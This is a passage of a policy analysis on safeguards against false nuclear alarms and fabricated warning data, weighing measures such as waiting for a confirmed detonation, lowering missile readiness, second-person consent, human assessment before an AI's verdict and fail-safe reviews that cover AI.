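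| Decide now, launch later | Yes | Yes, if the delay outlasts the predicted impact | Somewhat, for silo missiles | No | Doubtful |
| Lower missile readiness | Yes, hours or days | Usually, because the truth emerges first | Yes, unless other forces survive | Yes for silos, hardly for submarines | Partly |
| A second person's consent | Little or none | Only with separate information | Slightly, without alternates | The law, but not the practice | Yes, if a lock enforces it |
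| Human assessment before the AI's | No | It catches AI errors but not false sensor data | No | No | Doubtful |
| Direct contact with the supposed attacker | No | Sometimes | No, if other preparations continue | Yes, by using the line | If both sides practise |
| Fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Not directly | It can find weaknesses in advance | No | Partly, if governments publish results | Its repairs might |

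### No launch before a confirmed detonation

Under one proposed rule, the president would not order a nuclear launch until at least one nuclear weapon had exploded. American sensors that detect nuclear explosions could support this rule because, according to SI 534-16, a ground site passes their reports to all users of strategic missile warning. Hayes notes that these reports could also help establish who was responsible.

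Waiting for an explosion would delay the launch order for silo missiles by little more than 2 to 5 minutes, because the last chance to launch them on warning comes that long before impact. In a real attack, those minutes determine whether the missiles leave before the warheads hit the silos. The delay makes almost no difference to submarines at sea. Waiting also prevents a false alarm from starting a war, whether the cause is sunlight, a broken chip or forged data that has fooled every sensor.

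The rule would still allow the country to save some silo missiles if the attack came in stages. Suppose submarine missiles hit Washington after 11 minutes and the warheads aimed at the silos are due after 30. A surviving successor would know that the attack was real and would have 14 to 17 minutes to decide, allowing 2 to 5 minutes to carry out an order. The attacker could prevent this by making all the warheads land together, but the intercontinental missiles would then have to launch first, giving American leaders most of half an hour to reach shelter.

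A nuclear explosion doesn't show who caused it. Barrett and colleagues include nuclear terrorism in their model because one country could mistake a terrorist's bomb for an attack by the other. A stricter rule would count an explosion only if it happened where and when the warning had predicted. A bomb smuggled into a port would fail this test, since no sensor would have tracked a missile heading there. To pass the test, a terrorist would need both a nuclear bomb and a convincing false track.

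If sensors detect no explosion, that result also needs checking. SI 534-16 gives a detection system its best rating, green, for covering at least 75 percent of the area under threat, so sensors with that rating could still miss an explosion. A telephone call to the predicted target would be a good second check.

Other countries could not verify that the United States would follow the rule, because the silo missiles would remain ready to fire and a president could abandon the rule with a single order. This uncertainty partly helps deterrence, since an enemy could not count on the United States to wait. But the rule would not reassure an enemy who fears an American first strike.

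### Deciding now and launching later

The president could order retaliation at once but schedule it for several hours later, with the option to cancel. Officers would use the time to prepare forces and check the warning. This would let the president decide before the deadline without ordering an immediate strike. The experiments with an explicit "no launch" option suggest that listing an alternative to an immediate strike could affect the president's choice.

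The main difficulty with delaying a launch order is deciding what happens if nobody can reach the president when the delay ends. If the order stands unless the president cancels it, a communications failure could turn a false alarm into a war. If the order lapses unless the president confirms it, an attack that kills the president could also prevent retaliation.

A president who can cancel a launch order might give it too easily. Suppose a president would order an immediate launch in 5 percent of convincing false alarms, but a delayed launch in 50 percent. If one cancellation in 100 failed to get through, 0.5 percent of the false alarms would end in a launch, a tenth as many as without the delay. If one in 10 failed, the figure would be 5 percent, the same as without the delay. These numbers are invented, but they show that the proposal depends on the reliability of the link that carries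 the cancellation. That link would be an obvious target for anyone trying to start a war with fabricated data.

A short delay is much less useful. A president who decides at minute 15 and sets the launch for minute 25 gains no more evidence than one who decides at minute 25. Ordering early helps mainly if the president dies before minute 25. A delay of several hours would last past the predicted impact and expose a fabricated warning. But a real attack would have destroyed many of the silo missiles by then, so the proposal suits submarines best.

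### Lowering missile readiness

A country can also make a quick launch physically impossible by storing warheads away from the missiles, removing a part the missiles need to launch, or blocking the silo lids. Security forces used a crude version of the last method in 1984, when they parked a truck on a Minuteman silo.

In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the group's director argues that 15 minutes is too short to decide whether to launch. He calls for ending launch on warning, taking all nuclear missiles off high alert and phasing out land-based intercontinental missiles. Phasing out the land-based missiles would require a change in the law. Every year since the 2017 budget, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 of them, and FAS's *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the 2026 defence act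 moved this minimum into the permanent US Code.

Lower readiness delays any launch until after a fabricated attack has failed to arrive, though it does not make the fabrication easier to detect. If crews needed 24 hours to prepare a missile and a false attack was due to land in 30 minutes, commanders would learn that it was false long before the missile was ready.

#### The race to restore readiness

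The main objection to storing warheads apart from their missiles is that a crisis could trigger a race to refit them. Suppose two countries each keep 400 warheads in storage and can refit 20 missiles a day. A country that started two days early would have 40 missiles ready while its rival had none. Those 40 warheads could destroy a handful of storage sites and leave the rival's silo missiles without warheads, even though they could not destroy 400 silos. Knowing this, the rival might start refitting at the first rumour, so a forged mobilisation order could set off the race.

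There are two good replies. If some submarines remain at sea with their warheads on board, the country that wins the race still faces retaliation, so it has much less to gain from winning. A race lasting days is also safer than one lasting minutes, because leaders have time to talk to each other and investigate the rumour.

Designers could also reduce the danger by leaving each warhead on its missile and having crews remove a smaller part and store it near the silo. An attacker would then have to hit hundreds of storage places instead of a few. But crews could restore the missiles sooner, and inspectors would have more trouble confirming that no spare part was hidden nearby. The measures that add the most time and are easiest to verify also tend to leave the force most exposed to attack, which is a dilemma for a country without many submarines.

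The strongest argument for lower readiness is that inspectors can verify it by looking into silos or counting stored warheads, whereas they cannot verify a president's intentions. They cannot easily check submarines on patrol, whose safety depends on their location staying secret. Inspections would also need a new agreement, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

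### A second person's consent

Congress could require someone else, such as the vice president or the defence secretary, to agree before the president orders a nuclear launch.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains why such a rule would meet resistance. He writes about armed forces that come to rely on AI, but borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. "Integrity of command" means that forces act only on genuine orders. "Containment" limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can control. "Soundness of command" checks whether the order is good, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve it. Commanders usually welcome the first two because these protect their own control. They often resist checks on soundness, which constrain them and usually need their agreement.

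Codes and encryption prove only that the president gave the order. If fabricated warning data has deceived the president, the order is still genuine and will pass every authentication check.

A second person would help only if they judged the evidence independently. Suppose each of two people would believe a false alarm 30 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both will believe it 9 percent of the time. If they listen to the same briefing on the same call, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the figure could stay close to 30 percent. It would therefore make sense to choose someone who gets the evidence another way, such as an officer with direct access to the sensor feeds. That officer would need enough standing to refuse a president, but American tradition gives civilians the final say over the military.

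Finding the second person takes time and gives an attacker another way to prevent retaliation. If each person has a 90 percent chance of surviving and staying in contact, both will be available 81 percent of the time. If any of three people can give the second consent, the chance of getting both consents rises to almost 90 percent, assuming that one attack would not kill them all. Alternates answer most of this objection, but each one is another person whom fabricated warning data could deceive.

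### A human assessment before the AI's verdict

A warning centre could guard against automation bias by hiding the AI's assessment until an officer had examined the sensor data and recorded their own. If the assessments differed, both would go up the chain of command.

It is essential to record a person's judgement before they see the machine's advice. In the nine-country experiment, many participants changed their first answers after receiving advice, so seeing the evidence first does not protect people from automation bias if they can revise their view without a record. If commanders also receive the original answer, they can tell whether the person and the machine agreed independently or the person changed their answer after seeing the machine's.

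Hiding the AI's verdict uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. If the program needs five seconds and the crew has two minutes, the crew could wait almost the full two minutes to see the verdict. A larger crew could avoid this by having one officer work with the AI and another without it.

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that the warning system be able to work without AI. The second recommendation supports the first, because officers who never work without the AI will gradually lose the skill to question it.

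None of this would expose false data introduced before it reached the officer. The officer and the program would both receive the same fabricated data, and might both correctly find that it showed an attack. The procedure is worth having for AI errors, which may become more common, but it is a weak defence against fabrication.

### Direct contact with the supposed attacker

A leader who receives a warning could call the country that appears to be attacking. In the earlier crisis example with frequent fabrications, an alarm is 49 percent likely to be true. If an innocent government would always deny an attack and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time, a denial lowers that probability only to 48 percent.

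A detail that officers can check, such as the launch site and planned path of a research rocket, is far more useful. Suppose an innocent government could supply such a detail 80 percent of the time, and an attacker could fake one only 5 percent of the time. If officers received one, the same alarm would be about 6 percent likely to be true.

Officers can supply such details more easily if they have them beforehand. SI 534-16 sorts planned American and Canadian launches, and some cooperative ones, by whether sensors are likely to detect them and whether they could lead to a report. Research rockets have their own category, for launches that sensors could detect but probably will not. A similar arrangement between rivals, with notices sent directly to radar crews, would have let Russian crews identify the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

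Direct contact is better for explaining a real rocket launch than for showing that a reported launch never happened. A government accused on the basis of fabricated data could offer live pictures of its silos, but the two sides would need to have agreed in advance how to authenticate them, and the pictures could not show where all its submarines were.

The call itself could be fake, as the imitation of Marco Rubio's voice showed. Both governments would need a line with strong authentication, and the people at each end would need to practise using it. Higgins calls for stronger crisis channels focused on AI. A useful channel would let one government tell the other that its AI system had produced a false warning, before the other noticed the first government's forces going on alert.

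An attacker might use the line to stall. Officers can guard against this by continuing to check the warning and protect their forces during the call, so that it doesn't use up decision time.

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures, which he considers a minimum step towards meeting their legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. Each side would then know what the other might mistake for an attack. But a fabricator would also learn from the procedures which checks to defeat. Governments could share how they classify launches and whom to call, while keeping their detection thresholds secret.

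### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

NTI defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct these reviews and to examine AI as part of them. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them properly and that human judgement is central. NTI thinks these assumptions may no longer hold.

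The review should also cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support, since NTI writes that AI is already moving into all three. A reviewer could trace a hypothetical false report from its source to the president and note who could have questioned it. The reviewer might also find that two supposedly independent confirmations pass through the same computer.

The value of a review depends on what governments fix afterwards, since it does not slow decisions during an alarm. Before the 1979 false alarm, NORAD had asked unsuccessfully for a separate test computer, which shows that identifying a weakness is not enough.

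The Senate committee's bill contains two measures that could support such reviews if they applied to warning software. One would create a record of failures and near misses in military AI. The other would have the Pentagon's testing office check that AI systems work against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods when something fails, which is the right standard for fabricated data. However, Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

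Outsiders could verify that a review had taken place, but governments would keep many of the findings secret. They could still publish how many weaknesses they had found and how many they had repaired, without describing them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A shared commitment to hold reviews would be one of the easier first steps, because no country would have to change how quickly it can launch.

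### Losing command while waiting

Anyone who proposes waiting has to explain who would order retaliation if the attack killed the president. Wright and Fetter propose making sure that a successor survives. Much as the Soviet Perimeter system did, a country could also authorize officers in advance to retaliate if they had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with every civilian leader. Delegation would make waiting safer, but someone fabricating warning data might find an isolated officer easier to deceive.

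Torges's idea of containment could limit the damage. If each officer controlled only a small part of the force, such as the missiles on one submarine, one deceived officer could not launch everything. But a single submarine can carry enough warheads to kill millions of people, so the disaster would be smaller but still intolerable. Requiring agreement between two of these officers, in different places and with different sources, would add protection but somewhat reduce reliability.

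The loss of command is a better reason to improve succession than to launch on warning. Launching on warning may be too slow against the fastest attacks.

### Two-action release and the test of a crisis

Under SI 534-16, site commanders may suspend a safeguard called "two-action release" in a crisis or war. In peacetime, it requires operators to press twice to send a theatre missile warning. The rule controls warning messages, not weapons, and Hayes stresses that it differs from the two-person rule because one operator performs both actions.

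The second press guards against accidental presses. If an operator presses the button by accident once in 1,000 opportunities, and the two presses are independent, two accidental presses happen once in a million opportunities.

Requiring an operator to press a button twice delays the decision without giving the operator any new evidence. An operator who mistakes sunlight for a missile will press the second time as readily as the first. If the software showed the radar data or a colleague's objection between the two presses, the same short pause could also catch some mistakes of judgement.

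The comparison with nuclear launch is limited because the rule covers only theatre warning, where commanders tolerate more false reports. Still, if the military made an exception to a safeguard that takes about a second, it would probably want one to a ten-minute delay. Barrett and colleagues assume that countries relax the two-sensor rule in the same way.

Whether a safeguard lasts depends largely on who can remove it and how long that takes. A site commander can end two-action release alone and immediately. A president could drop the requirement to wait for a detonation just as quickly, and an officer who is supposed to assess data before seeing the AI's assessment could defeat that rule by glancing at a colleague's screen. A lock that needs two people's codes is harder to bypass, and returning a stored warhead to its missile takes time even after the order is given.

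A safeguard that nobody can remove during a false alarm will also remain in place during a real attack. A country should therefore make a delay permanent only if its surviving forces would let it accept that delay in a real attack. A country with submarines at sea could accept waiting for a detonation. Almost any country could accept the delay from a second button press, so the crisis exception in SI 534-16 is hard to justify.
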